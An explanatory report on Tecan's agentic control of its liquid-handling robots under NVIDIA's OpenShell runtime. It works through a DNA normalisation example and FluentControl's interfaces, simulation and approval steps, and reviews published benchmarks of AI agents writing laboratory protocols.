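# Tecan's agentic control of lab automation, secured by NVIDIA OpenShell

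## What Tecan and NVIDIA announced

On 2 December 2026, the Swiss instrument maker Tecan announced "agentic control", its term for letting AI agents plan, simulate and execute procedures on laboratory robots. Tecan presented it as the next step in a collaboration with the chip maker NVIDIA, whose open-source software OpenShell limits what the agents can access and records what they try to access.

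### Liquid handlers, agents and runtimes

Much of the bench work in biology and clinical testing consists of moving small measured volumes of liquid between containers. People do this by hand with a pipette or use a liquid handler, a robot whose arm carries pipettes over a flat work surface called a deck. Tubes, troughs of reagent and plastic plates stand in known positions on the deck. A typical plate has 96 or 384 small wells, and using the robot avoids the errors people make when they lose count partway through.

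The robot follows a protocol, which lists the steps of a procedure in order, with volumes, positions, times and temperatures. In a dilution series, one of the most common jobs, the robot puts 100 microlitres of buffer into each of twelve wells, then adds 100 microlitres of a drug solution to the first and mixes. It moves 100 microlitres of that mixture to the second well, mixes, and repeats this along the row, so that each well holds half the concentration of the one before. If the first volume is wrong, every later well is wrong too, but the plate looks normal. The vendor's instrument software turns the written steps into movements of the robot's arm. Tecan's software for its Fluent robots is called FluentControl.

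Tecan was founded in 1980, has about 3,000 employees and had sales of 883 million Swiss francs in 2025. Besides the Fluent, it makes a liquid handler called Veya, which it markets to laboratories of all sizes, as well as instruments and components that partner companies distribute. It also offers Introspect, a cloud platform that analyses laboratory data. *How Tecan uses NVIDIA’s BioNeMo Agent Toolkit to flag lab risks* (Buntz, 2026) describes the agents built into Introspect as the company's latest bet.

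An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools to reach a goal. A chatbot asked for a dilution protocol returns text for a person to act on, while an agent with enough access could also load the protocol into the instrument software and start the run. NVIDIA describes agents as able to read files, use tools, write and run code, and carry out workflows across a company's systems. It places OpenShell's controls in the agent's environment rather than in the model or the application.

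OpenShell is a runtime, the software layer in which an agent runs and through which its actions pass. NVIDIA says it denies access by default and enforces its rules outside the agent's process, where the model's output cannot influence them.

One reason for a laboratory to have an agent control a robot that already works is to reduce tedious work. In European Biotechnology's *The emergence of agentic AI in lab automation*, Marco Ravot-Licheri, Tecan's head of digital for life sciences, complains of "highly educated, smart people spending a lot of time doing repetitive tasks", such as measuring reagents and watching experiment parameters. Automation has only partly solved this problem, because somebody still has to program the robot, connect it to the other instruments and rewrite the protocol when the experiment changes.

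Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) says that setting up and integrating a laboratory's hardware usually takes weeks, if not months, because most devices do not communicate with each other and specialists must build each link by hand. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, introduces a shared specification through which agents can operate microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms, and says it cuts this time to hours or minutes. It also describes agents that work through the night, adjust parameters during an experiment and sometimes recover from a hardware error with nobody present. The integration problem is familiar to anyone who has tried to make a plate reader and a liquid handler from different vendors work together, but Tecan and Anthropic both have a commercial interest here, and neither offers a measurement of the time a laboratory saves.

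The larger ambition is a closed loop, in which the results of one experiment determine the next. The robot prepares a plate, a plate reader measures it, the agent examines the numbers and picks new concentrations, and the robot prepares another plate. People in drug discovery also call this lab-in-the-loop. If the problem is narrow enough, a statistical program can choose the next set of conditions without an AI agent. An agent is attractive because it might also cope when the next experiment needs a different protocol, not just different numbers in the same one.

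### The release of 2 December 2026

Tecan's central claim is that the new capability enables AI agents "to plan, simulate and execute laboratory protocols on Tecan automation systems", with the aim of speeding up drug discovery and personalised medicine. Tecan does not elaborate on the three verbs. "Execute" is the clearest and most consequential, because it means that the robot moves. "Simulate" could mean rehearsing the arm's movements in software, which would catch a collision or a missing rack of tips, or it could also include predicting what happens in the wells. The first reading is safer, because such rehearsals are ordinary in laboratory automation, while predicting what happens in the wells would be remarkable.

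OpenShell's part gets a list of four items:

- Agents run in a contained environment, walled off from the rest of the computer and the network.
- OpenShell manages the credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) that open laboratory systems.
- Agents can make outbound connections only to approved destinations, so an attempt to send assay results to an unknown server should fail.
- An audit log records every access request, whether OpenShell allowed or blocked it.

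All four govern what an agent may access and with whom it may communicate. None of them checks whether 100 microlitres was the right volume. Tecan also speaks of making every agent decision auditable, but the log records requests for access, and a decision involves more than that. Tecan calls OpenShell "an additional layer of security and governance", which implies that other layers exist, but it does not describe them. They might include checks in the instrument software or interlocks on the machine, which are devices or fixed rules that stop it in an unsafe state regardless of the software's commands. Anyone judging an installation would have to find out which other layers it has.

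Hal Wehrenberg, Tecan's vice president for global services and digital innovation, says laboratory managers "remain actively involved" while agents plan and run experiments. He says this is meant to solve what he calls the black box problem, and that every AI action must be tracked and controlled. He particularly recommends OpenShell to people who build closed-loop systems. This advice is sensible but limited. In a closed loop, nobody looks at each step as it happens, so a manager may have only a record to go on the next morning.

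OpenShell is a general product with several uses, including laboratories. The Tecan release came out in the same week as NVIDIA's GTC conference in Washington, where Delgado (2026), in *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access*, announced that OpenShell was coming to Perplexity's Portable Computer and to Arc, a desktop agent from the business software company ServiceNow. The summary at the top of NVIDIA's main release of 1 December uses Verily Pre as its healthcare example instead of Tecan. Verily Pre is a platform from the health company Verily on which researchers develop agents. Because OpenShell serves both office agents and pipetting robots, it presumably has no built-in information about pipettes, so the combined system has to get its information about decks, tips and volumes from Tecan's software, the AI model or the laboratory.

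### From the March agreement to the agents in Introspect

BriefGlance's *Tecan Partners with NVIDIA to Drive AI-Powered Lab Automation* dates the companies' agreement to 17 March 2026, and analytica-world's *Tecan aims to bring unused lab data to life with NVIDIA* (2026) reported it a day later. The companies called their goal Data-Driven Labs. They started from the premise that laboratories collect a lot of data and leave much of it unused.

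According to Medical Device Developments' *Tecan to create Data-Driven Labs with NVIDIA*, Tecan would build NVIDIA's models and software libraries into its own products and link scientific data (the results of experiments) with operational data (machine records such as run times, error messages and idle hours). Monica Manotas, Tecan's chief executive, conceded that AI "has yet to realize its full potential in the lab space", which was a fair assessment in March and may still be.

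BriefGlance lists three strands of work: Agentic AI Introspect, Discovery Introspect, and Physical AI for the next generation of instruments. Physical AI means AI that senses and acts in the physical world, usually through a robot. The first two strands are named after the analytics platform, Introspect, and none is named for agents that run today's liquid handlers. The December capability may have grown out of the first strand or the third. Tecan presents it only as another milestone, and still describes advances in physical AI as yet to come.

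On 23 June NVIDIA (2026) launched the BioNeMo Agent Toolkit, a collection of software that gives agents tools for biology, chemistry, genomics and drug discovery. It includes NVIDIA's Nemotron language models, its BioNeMo tools for the life sciences, and OpenShell. The drug maker Lilly and the chemistry software firm Schrödinger were among the adopters. On 24 June Tecan (2026) announced that it had used the toolkit to put agents into Introspect. Lab Manager's *Tecan Brings Agentic AI to Introspect Platform with NVIDIA BioNeMo Agent Toolkit* called this the first concrete milestone of the March agreement and counted Tecan among the first automation vendors to adopt the toolkit. NVIDIA's announcement, as reprinted by Surgical Robotics Technology, also lists Automata, HighRes, Thermo Fisher and Medra among the laboratory firms connecting their systems to BioNeMo.

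The agents in Introspect continuously analyse a laboratory's data, workflows and system performance, look for patterns that limit throughput, and recommend actions. In Scientist Live's *Q&A*, Ravot-Licheri said that laboratories used to learn of an error after it had happened, and that the agents now make it possible to be warned beforehand. Buntz likewise says the agents are meant to flag risks before a run fails.

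Suppose a liquid handler fails to pick up a tip once in a thousand attempts, and over three weeks that rises to twice, then five times. No single run looks bad enough to investigate. An agent that reads the error records of every run could notice the trend and recommend a service visit before a failure ruins a plate of samples. A technician would then book the visit, or ignore the recommendation if they decided the agent was mistaken.

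In December the technician's place in that chain became less certain. Tecan wrote of agents that "not only analyze laboratory data but also act on it". Bad advice from the Introspect agents leads to a needless service call or, at worst, a missed warning, and a person has a chance to question it first. A bad action on a liquid handler uses up reagents and samples, some of which, such as a patient's biopsy, cannot be replaced. It can also produce a plate of plausible but wrong data that somebody later relies on. The step from advice to action is therefore much bigger than the step from ordinary analytics to advice, though Tecan calls both milestones.

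This also explains why OpenShell became more prominent. It was already part of the toolkit in June, but Tecan did not name it and wrote only that its work with NVIDIA covered the "agentic guardrails" that responsible use requires. An agent that reads analytics and writes recommendations can leak data, and one that holds an instrument's credentials can also run the instrument.

### "Now a reality"

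Wehrenberg calls agentic control "no longer a vision" and "now a reality". Tecan is more careful elsewhere in the release, describing the closed loop as a vision toward which the new capability is "a decisive step" and saying that recent advances "lay the foundation" for laboratories to adopt autonomous workflows. The overall position is coherent, but narrower than Wehrenberg's quotation. Tecan claims that agents can operate its robots today, while routine, self-directing experimentation remains a goal.

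Tecan's release gives very little detail for checking even the narrower claim. Tecan refers only to "Tecan automation systems", so a laboratory cannot tell whether the announcement covers its Fluent or a Tecan-made instrument bought through a partner company. Tecan also does not name an AI model. Models differ a good deal in how well they carry out long tasks, and the choice of model can affect whether a laboratory's protocols and results go to an outside company's servers. The use of OpenShell does not show where the data goes, because NVIDIA offers it for open and closed models, both in the cloud and on sites with no outside connection.

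Tecan doesn't name a customer, price or availability date either. It reports no test results, such as the number of protocols that agents have run, their failure rate, or a comparison with protocols written by trained staff. These omissions are not unusual in a press release, and they are not evidence that the system works badly. But "reality" could mean anything from one successful demonstration in Tecan's own laboratory to a product that several customers use daily. The talk of foundations and next steps fits an early system better than a finished one, though that is an inference from tone.

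Other announcements from the same year were clearer about what was on offer and how far along it was. In June Tecan said that early access to the enhanced Introspect was available to pharmaceutical, biotechnology and clinical laboratories. In August Anthropic called its hardware specification a research preview, invited laboratories to apply, and said it was sharing an early version partly to build safety evaluations with its partners. For agentic control, Tecan refers readers to its own web page on agentic AI and to an NVIDIA post on healthcare. A laboratory considering a purchase would do well to ask Tecan to identify the instrument and the model and to share the test record.

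Wehrenberg says that managers remain actively involved. This could mean that a person approves each protocol after the simulation and before the robot moves, or that a person reads the log afterwards. Tecan does not specify which it has built.

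## From a scientist's request to a run on the instrument

Tecan's Sampler 500 robots automated pipetting in 1985. Platforms from 1995 to 2015 automated the workflow but, as R&D World puts it, left the scientist "to write, validate and troubleshoot the method". An agent is supposed to take on much of that remaining work. Tecan doesn't name a programming interface or other technical route in the December release, so outsiders can't tell exactly how its agents do this. But FluentControl's documentation is public, and so are several tools that laboratories already use to connect outside programs to liquid handlers. The table gives a sensible division of work based on that general practice, though Tecan's own may differ.

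| Step | The agent | The instrument software | A person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Asks about anything the request leaves open | Has no part yet | States the goal and which samples are scarce |
| Plan | Works out steps, volumes and order | Has no part yet | Sets limits, such as the smallest volume to pipette |
| Translation | Picks a stored method and fills in values, or writes a new script | Turns commands into arm movements | Validates the pipetting settings |
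| Simulation | Runs it, corrects errors, reports warnings | Flags impossible commands and collisions | Judges the warnings that remain |
| Approval | Presents the plan | Can restrict operators to validated methods | Approves or rejects |
| Execution | Starts the run and follows its status | Moves the arms and halts on faults | Loads the deck, decides on faults that affect samples |
| Result | Compares measurements with the target | Supplies the run records | Judges surprising results |
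| Next plan | Proposes the next run | Has no part yet | Sets the stopping rule, approves new kinds of step |

### Planning the dilution of 96 DNA samples

For example, a scientist might have a plate of 96 DNA samples at different concentrations and ask the agent to bring each one to 10 nanograms per microlitre (ng/µL) in 50 µL. Laboratories call this normalisation, and do it so that every sample enters the next procedure, such as sequencing, with the same amount of DNA.

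Each finished well must hold 10 ng/µL × 50 µL = 500 ng. The robot therefore divides 500 ng by the sample's concentration to get the volume of sample to take, then adds a diluent, usually water or a buffer, to reach 50 µL. For a sample at 40 ng/µL, that is 12.5 µL of sample and 37.5 µL of diluent.

At 400 ng/µL the same formula gives 1.25 µL, which is too little to pipette accurately. If the robot is off by a quarter of a microlitre, the well ends up anywhere from 8 to 12 ng/µL. The agent should plan a tenfold dilution first, for instance 10 µL of sample in 90 µL of diluent, and then take 12.5 µL of the result. The same pipetting error is then at most 2.5 per cent of either transfer. However, this uses 10 µL of the original sample instead of 1.25 µL, which hardly matters for DNA from a bacterial culture but could matter a lot for DNA from a biopsy. The agent can't tell which it has unless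 someone has specified the source.

At 8 ng/µL, the draw would be 62.5 µL, which is more than the final volume. Changing the volume would not help, because adding diluent cannot make a sample more concentrated. The agent must report that this sample cannot reach the target. It can offer alternatives, such as using the sample undiluted or concentrating it by another procedure, but the scientist should choose, since the choice depends on what the DNA is for. The danger is that the plan caps the draw at 50 µL and labels the well 10 ng/µL like its neighbours. A sample at 12 ng/µL poses a less obvious problem. The formula gives a draw of 41.7 µL, which is within the final volume, but the well may have only 30 µL left.

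None of this arithmetic needs an AI model. Labmate Online's *New Automation Software takes Precision and Accuracy in Liquid Handling* reported some time ago that FluentControl had gained standard commands for quantification and normalisation. An agent should leave the division to such a command or to a few lines of ordinary code, so that a person can check one formula instead of 96 answers. The agent is more useful for finding the concentrations, noticing the samples that don't fit, and asking which diluent to use.

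The agent can easily assign concentrations to the wrong wells, because a plate reader may export its readings row by row while the liquid handler's software numbers the wells down the columns. If the agent pairs the two lists without converting them, only the corner wells A1 and H12 are sure to get the right volume, even though every number in the plan would still look reasonable.

### Turning the plan into commands

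In FluentControl, a script is a list of commands that the robot carries out in order. A method consists of one or more scripts that share a worktable, which is the software's model of the deck. An instruction such as "Take 12.5 µL from well C4" omits settings such as how fast to draw the liquid and how far below the surface to put the tip. FluentControl stores most of these settings in a liquid class, which covers one type of liquid and one way of pipetting it.

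It is not always safe for an agent to pick one of the software's ready-made liquid classes by name. According to *ReadMe FluentControl 3.9* (2026), Tecan has verified one default class for whole blood only at 200 µL. At other volumes, the robot draws a small air gap into the tip and then fails to expel it. Under Tecan's *FluentControl™ Application Software Manual* (2023), a "key operator", a specialist with extensive knowledge of the application, writes and validates methods, and the laboratory is responsible for checking that the pipetted volumes are accurate enough for the procedure.

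A laboratory can choose how much of this work to give the agent. In the most restrictive arrangement, a specialist writes and validates a normalisation method once, and the agent supplies only a list of source wells, destination wells and volumes. The agent can still get the numbers wrong, but it cannot choose a bad liquid class or send the arm somewhere new. If the agent writes whole scripts, it can handle more unfamiliar jobs but can also make many more mistakes. The restrictive arrangement is enough for the DNA job, and anything looser would be hard to justify. More freedom is easiest to justify in research where each experiment needs a different procedure, but that research also has the least validated work to compare the agent's script with.

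### Ways to reach the liquid handler

FluentControl runs on the Windows computer connected to the robot. People normally operate it through its screens, but other programs can also control it through its application programming interface (API). They can start a method, read and change variables, and pause, resume or stop a run. They can also open what Tecan calls an execution channel to send commands to a method in progress.

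UniteLabs offers software connectors for laboratory instruments, and its *Connect & Run a Method* gives the sequence of steps for the FluentControl connector. The outside program requests a list of runnable methods, prepares one by name and starts it. It then waits a few seconds for the channel to open, because FluentControl sends no signal when it is ready. After the last command, the program must finish the channel before closing the method. If it closes the method first, someone must restart FluentControl by hand, which would end an overnight run.

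With some robots from Hamilton and Agilent, UniteLabs' software can send commands directly to the instrument. On a Fluent, FluentControl sits between the two and controls the instrument. This is somewhat reassuring, but FluentControl makes its main check for errors when somebody edits a script, so a laboratory should test how it handles a faulty command that arrives through the channel instead.

The interface also changes. FluentControl 3.9, released in August 2026, introduced a third version of the API and dropped support for COM, an older Windows mechanism for connecting programs. The PowerShell example in the 2023 manual uses COM, so an agent that follows the manual will write code that no longer connects. An agent should also avoid the general-purpose command for actions the API doesn't otherwise cover, because Tecan does not document its input format and warns that it can change between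 versions.

Some agents can also operate a program as a person would, by reading the screen and clicking. This is a poor way to run a pipetting robot, particularly from another computer. Tecan has not tested FluentControl with Microsoft's Remote Desktop and will not investigate crashes caused by using it.

SiLA 2 is an open communication standard intended to let instruments from different makers work together in one application. As CETONI's *SiLA 2 Add-on* explains, the instrument usually acts as the server, which offers functions, and the control software as the client, which calls them. Tecan's brochure *FluentControl* advertises the software as a client that can control any SiLA-ready device with its default driver, which helps if the robot has to pass a plate to another maker's centrifuge. For an agent to control the robot through SiLA 2, a server would need to offer FluentControl's functions.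 NuGet's *Tecan.Sila2.NetCore* lists Tecan developer packages for both clients and servers, so an integrator could build one. SiLA 2 standardizes how a program calls a function on an instrument, but the integrator still has to find out whether "dispense" means the same thing on two machines.

PyLabRobot, by contrast, is an open-source Python library with one set of commands for picking up tips, drawing liquid and dispensing it on robots from several makers. It translates these commands into each robot's own low-level instructions, largely bypassing the vendor's software. This suits agents, which tend to write Python well, and lets a laboratory read and change every line. But the laboratory also loses the vendor's collision checks and liquid classes, and has to replace them or do without. PyLabRobot's Tecan support began with the Freedom EVO, the generation before the Fluent, so a laboratory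 with a Fluent would need to confirm that it is supported before planning around it. Another route to the Freedom EVO is TU Berlin's *tecan_remote Package*, which starts scripts on it from another computer.

All of these connect a program to an instrument, while the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an AI model to programs. An MCP server gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. The model picks a tool and supplies the inputs, and the server runs the tool and returns the result. Anthropic names MCP as one way for agents to use its hardware specification. A small MCP server for a Fluent could use FluentControl's API to provide four tools, which would list the methods, simulate a plan, submit the plan for approval and start it.

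The design of those tools matters more than the protocol. MCP permits a tool that accepts any command, which gives the agent control of the whole robot. It also permits a start tool that accepts only the identifier of an approved plan, which gives the agent very little control.

In a laboratory with many machines, the agent might connect to scheduling software instead of to each instrument. Tecan's scheduling software, FlowPilot, works with FluentControl and more than 220 devices from other makers. Each device needs a driver, the software that links it to the rest of the system, and *Lab Automation in 2026* (Saram Consulting, 2026) calls the driver layer the weakest link in the chain. An agent doesn't remove that weakness, but it may help someone write a missing driver.

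### What a simulation can check

FluentControl can check a script in two ways before a run. Whenever somebody adds or edits a command, the context check looks for errors, marks faulty commands in red and prevents a script with errors from running. A 3D simulator can then play the whole run on a virtual instrument, which has the same arms and tips as the real robot if the simulator has a copy of the robot's configuration file. The simulator needs no licence and works on a separate computer, so an agent could write, simulate and correct a script many times without using the robot. Tecan's "simulate" may refer to this simulator.

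The check of positions and reach is the best-developed part. FluentControl surrounds every object on the deck with an imaginary box, and a component called PathFinder plans routes for the arms that avoid the boxes. PathFinder controls a pipetting arm as it travels between plates, but is inactive when the arm goes down into a well or tube. Tecan gives the example of a tube that is longer than the tip, so that the arm hits the rim before the tip reaches the bottom. Tecan asks laboratories to verify that all the movements they want are physically possible.

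The software also tracks the volume in each well. If someone typed in the starting volume, the software can show a well as full when it holds only 30 µL. FluentControl's optional Scheduler also relies on human estimates, because it builds its timetable from the duration the user enters for each step. When a step overruns, the Scheduler extends it by two minutes at a time, which can break a limit on a later step, such as a maximum incubation time.

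Context check has a gap that matters for the DNA job. When a script has branches, context check follows only those that the default values of its variables lead to, and it puts a yellow flag on the rest. For example, a script might dilute a sample first if its concentration is above 250 ng/µL and otherwise go straight to the final plate. With a default of 40 ng/µL, context check doesn't examine the pre-dilution unless someone temporarily changes the value. An agent can do this repeatedly if it has instructions to. A user can also switch off the automatic check and run an unverified script after confirming a warning, but no laboratory should give an agent that option.

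Ordinary software faults also get through. Tecan lists a known problem with certain short tips on the 96-channel arm, where FluentControl shows no error during editing but stops at run time because the pipetting is impossible. That wastes some time and perhaps a plate. A fault that produces no error message is worse. *FluentControl Revision History* (Huber, 2026) records that a transfer command for the same arm did not execute the correct volumes if the user had entered them as decimals, which version 3.9 fixed. A reviewer who saw 12.5 µL in such a script would have had no reason to object.

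A simulator of movements also leaves out many things that can go wrong. It assumes a particular plate, so it can't detect that a technician has put the wrong one on the deck. The mismatch between rows and columns also passes, since all 96 transfers are physically possible. The simulator doesn't show that a bubble can make the robot draw air instead of liquid, or that a reagent has degraded, since a degraded reagent moves through the tips exactly like a fresh one. One of FluentControl's run options also starts from the first position in the tip box and assumes that the box is full.

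Sensors can catch some of this during the run. A barcode scanner detects a wrong tube if the tube is labeled correctly. Pressure monitoring measures the air pressure in the tip as liquid enters or leaves, which can reveal a clot or a tip that is drawing air. Version 3.9 added detection of unusual pressure readings in both directions. An ordinary pipetting step would not reveal the degraded reagent, so to catch it a laboratory needs expiry dates in its records and control samples on the plate.

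### Approval and execution

The person approving the DNA run should be able to review a table of the 96 samples, with their concentrations and volumes, instead of reading a script. The top of the table should show the samples that need pre-dilution, those that cannot reach the target, and any that the robot would use up. The reviewer also needs the deck layout and the remaining warnings from the simulation. The approval should apply to one exact version of the plan and lapse if the agent changes anything afterwards.

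Approval functions in software need their own test. Huber lists a fault, corrected in version 3.8, that made FluentControl automatically approve imported scripts. Importing a file would be a natural way for an agent to deliver its work.

Review is harder when the agent sends commands one at a time through the execution channel, because there is no finished script to approve before the run. A laboratory could instead approve limits, such as which wells the agent may draw from and how much it may draw, and have a separate program reject any command outside them. This can work, but it is a weaker review because a harmful sequence can consist entirely of permitted steps, so a complete plan is better where the job allows one.

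Someone then loads the deck and compares it with the worktable on the screen. Tecan requires this comparison before users recover an interrupted run, and it is just as sensible before the first run.

During the run, the agent mostly waits unless something goes wrong. If a tip falls off during a transfer, FluentControl offers to disable that channel for the current pipetting sequence or abort the run. If the gripper arm loses a plate, the options are to abort or continue anyway. The manual lists both among the errors that require user interaction, but the API also lets an outside program read and respond to error messages, so an agent could handle these errors in place of the user.

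This is fine for some faults, such as a failed tip pickup, where trying again does no harm. But if the robot loses a tip after adding the diluent, disabling the channel can leave a well with 37.5 µL of diluent and no DNA, which looks like a finished sample at a glance. A laboratory would be wise to let only a person choose a response that continues the run with something missing. Nobody may be available overnight, so the laboratory has to decide in advance whether the robot should pause or abort, depending on how long the samples keep at room temperature.

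Recovering from an error can introduce another. In another fault that Huber lists as corrected in version 3.8, one way of recovering from a pressure error on a single channel reduced the volumes in all the other channels. The sample tracking report was also incorrect, so an agent that relied on it would have reported the wrong volumes.

### Reading the result and planning the next run

A completed run shows that the robot finished its movements, but only a measurement can show what is in the wells. Tecan tells laboratories to manually check the pipetted volumes after the run. For the DNA plate, the obvious test is to measure the concentrations again.

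The agent can then work out corrections. A well measured at 13 ng/µL in 50 µL holds 650 ng of DNA, so adding 15 µL of diluent brings it to 10 ng/µL in 65 µL. A well measured at 7 ng/µL needs more DNA. If the original sample was at 40 ng/µL, adding another 5 µL of it gives 550 ng in 55 µL, also 10 ng/µL. Both corrections exceed the requested 50 µL, so the agent has to either ask whether the volume matters or transfer exactly 50 µL to a new plate and leave the surplus in the well.

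If all 96 wells read 7 ng/µL, the same arithmetic leads to a bad correction. That many errors of the same size and direction probably have one cause, perhaps wrong starting concentrations, a miscalibrated plate reader or a wrong liquid class. Topping up every well would use more of every sample, and if the reader is wrong, it would spoil a correct plate. A good agent would stop and report the pattern, and a person should find the cause before the robot moves again.

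Somebody therefore has to set a stopping rule for a closed loop before the first run. For this job, the rule could allow one correction per well, allow none if more than ten wells are off in the same direction, and require at least 10 µL of every original sample to be left in the plate.

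## How reliably agents have run laboratory work

In December 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published Coscientist, a system in which OpenAI's GPT-4 designed, planned and carried out chemistry experiments. They demonstrated it on six tasks, according to *From Generalist to Specialist* (2024), a survey of language models in chemistry. A handful of demonstrations can show that an agent is able to do such work, but not how often it fails. According to *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), researchers have since moved from asking whether a language model can call a robot to asking whether the whole system can catch its errors before they reach the experiment.

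The models have changed too. GPT-4 answered immediately, whereas current models reason through a problem first and are much better at writing and correcting code. Newer models have since replaced even the most recent ones tested below, so some of the failures may no longer occur.

Success rates for these systems can count valid scripts, completed runs or correct results. A script is valid if the robot's software accepts it, and a run is complete if the robot gets through every step. A result is correct if the wells contain what they should and the measurements are enough to answer the scientific question. The row and column mix-up in the DNA example leaves nearly every well wrong, even though the script is valid and the run finishes.

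### AutoLabs and its error checks

*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025), from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), gives one of the most detailed breakdowns of an agent's mistakes. The agent turns a chemist's request into an instruction file for Big Kahuna, a liquid handler made by Unchained Labs. A supervising agent talks to the user and passes work to five others, which clarify the request, calculate amounts, arrange the vials, add steps such as heating, and write out the procedure. Ordinary rule-based code then converts the procedure into the robot's file format. *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026) also recommends converting the output this way, because a model's free-form output is too unreliable to use directly as robot commands.

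The test had five experiments, ranging in difficulty from a set of eight calibration samples to a series of timed reactions across several plates. Panapitiya and colleagues tried 20 versions of the system, ten times each, using GPT-4o, the small reasoning model o3-mini, or a mixture. The agent had no human help, and whenever it asked a question, a program replied "Please use your best judgment and proceed".

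They compared the procedures with correct ones that they had written by hand, and calculated two scores. The F1 score covers the steps. It combines precision, the share of the agent's steps that belong in the procedure, with recall, the share of the required steps that the agent included:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If an agent writes 12 steps and these include 9 of the 10 required, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.9 and its F1 score is 0.82. F1 ignores the amounts, so a second score, the normalised root-mean-square error, covers those. It is the square root of the average squared error in the amount of each chemical in each vial, divided by the range of the correct amounts. If those amounts range from 0 to 1,000 µL, a score of 0.03 could mean that every amount is off by 30 µL, or that 99 amounts out of 100 are correct and one is off by 300 µL, which is a very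 different problem for a laboratory.

The best version for amounts scored about 0.03, and the best for steps reached an F1 of about 0.87. The choice of model mattered most. With a single agent, replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini cut the error in amounts by 75 per cent, while the average F1 rose only from 0.785 to 0.814. GPT-4o often got the steps right but the amounts wrong. In one experiment, the request specified an additive supplied as a 1 per cent solution, and GPT-4o treated the solution as the pure chemical, a mistake that a simulation of the robot's movements would not catch. For a 500 µL sample that should contain 1 per cent of the additive, this means adding 5 µL of the solution instead of 500 µL, which makes the sample a hundred times too weak.

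The F1 scores slightly understate performance, because some of the surplus steps only split one addition of water into several, which wastes time but does not change the chemistry. Other errors were real, such as missing commands to stir.

Panapitiya and colleagues also tested two ways of checking the finished procedure. In a guided check, the model works through a list of known mistakes, such as wrong units, missing delays or the wrong plate. In an unguided check, o3-mini rereads the conversation and the procedure up to five times, looking for any mistakes. Guided checks mainly improved the steps, while unguided checks mainly improved the amounts, reducing the error by 37 per cent for a single GPT-4o agent and by more than half for the other set-ups. Some of this gain probably came from having a reasoning model correct the GPT-4o agents' sums, rather than from the extra check itself. Some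 errors in the amounts still went undetected.

Calculation tools helped with the two most complex experiments but made another one worse. In that experiment, the agent looked up "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia", so the tool used the wrong concentration. Somebody therefore has to check what the agent enters into such a tool, as well as the formula.

Human help did not always improve the procedures either. Three data scientists and software engineers with little knowledge of chemistry answered the agent's questions without volunteering corrections. On the simple and moderately difficult experiments, the resulting procedures were less accurate than when the program told the agent to use its own judgment. An expert on the robot, who did correct mistakes, improved most of the results but overlooked missing stirring commands, caps assigned to the wrong plate and an unnecessary delay, perhaps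 because the expert was focused mostly on the chemical additions. A reviewer therefore needs more than a table of volumes if the procedure also involves heating, mixing or timing.

The preprint of *AutoLabs* claimed "near-expert procedural accuracy", but the version published in *Scientific Reports* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) says more cautiously that the system approaches expert-written procedures on the benchmark tested. Panapitiya and colleagues also warn that written instructions do not guarantee that a model will stay within the instrument's limits, and they require a person to verify the steps before execution.

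Outside the paper, the reported success rate for AutoLabs depends on which step the writer counts. PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) reports that AutoLabs translated the experiments correctly in every instance. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Inside AutoLabs*, reports that the instruction files loaded every time for four of the five experiments, with "occasional issues" on the fifth, and that the robot fully executed two. Rock-Torcivia does not say whether the other three failed on the robot or never reached it. None of these figures measures whether the reactions gave the expected products.

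### Scripts that work in software

Tests from the past twelve months include newer models, but a high score on one test is weak evidence of a high score on another. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) reports ten correct protocols out of ten, at about 71 seconds and 20 cents each. The task was to weigh one vial, and the main difficulty was ignoring irrelevant equipment such as a centrifuge. *BioProVLA-Agent* (2026) covers a harder task, turning written biology protocols into sequences of robot actions. The best of five recent models, Qwen3.6-Plus, had an F1 score of 0.71.

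*PRISM* (2026) compares how well five models plan a polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies DNA through cycles of heating and cooling. The system had up to three chances to correct each plan. With detailed instructions and several agents working together, GPT-5 scored 1.0, two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.80, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.67. A score of 0.80 here means that a plan met four of six criteria, so it isn't comparable with 0.80 for AutoLabs. All the models except GPT-5 made errors in formatting steps, which software can easily detect. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash got the reagent volumes wrong, which is much more dangerous because the script might still run.

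*Autonomous Liquid-handling Robotics Scripting for Accessible and Responsible Protein Engineering* introduces LabscriptAI, a group of agents that write Python scripts for several liquid handlers. On a benchmark of 55 tasks, 89.1 per cent of its scripts passed simulation. One reader of the preprint had seen scripts pass simulation but fail immediately on upload, and asked how many of LabscriptAI's would run on the robot.

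Other mistakes can go undetected even when the robot runs the script. *AEGIS* (2026) proposes 22 rules for checking that scripts meet the needs of particular assays, such as changing the tip between every PCR sample and the control that should contain no DNA. If the robot reuses a tip, the script is still valid and the run finishes, but the control may be contaminated, which would make the experiment worthless. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures and sample mix-ups among the ways a real biological experiment differs from one on paper.

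### From a script to sequenced DNA

In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) followed a few agent-written scripts through to a biological result. The task was Gibson assembly, a standard method for joining pieces of DNA. In the software part, the agents wrote a script for an Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost liquid handler, and an automatic grader checked the volumes, reagents and incubation as well as whether the code ran. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had perfect scores in all ten runs.

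Nine human experts averaged 0.20 on the same task, with up to five hours each and no AI assistance. They needed a biology background and at least two years of Python experience, but did not need experience with liquid handlers. The comparison suggests that the agents are better at this task than biologists who can program, but it does not show that they are better than automation engineers.

For the laboratory part, Liu and colleagues used an older model, o4-mini-high, and a larger robot, the Opentrons Flex. A human assistant gave the model the kit's instructions and webcam photographs of the deck, and told it which wells held the reagents and DNA. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the script. If the script did not compile, the assistant pasted in the error message and asked for a correction. Typical errors were an inexact plate name or a wrong gripper command, and the model consistently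 fixed them after seeing the message once.

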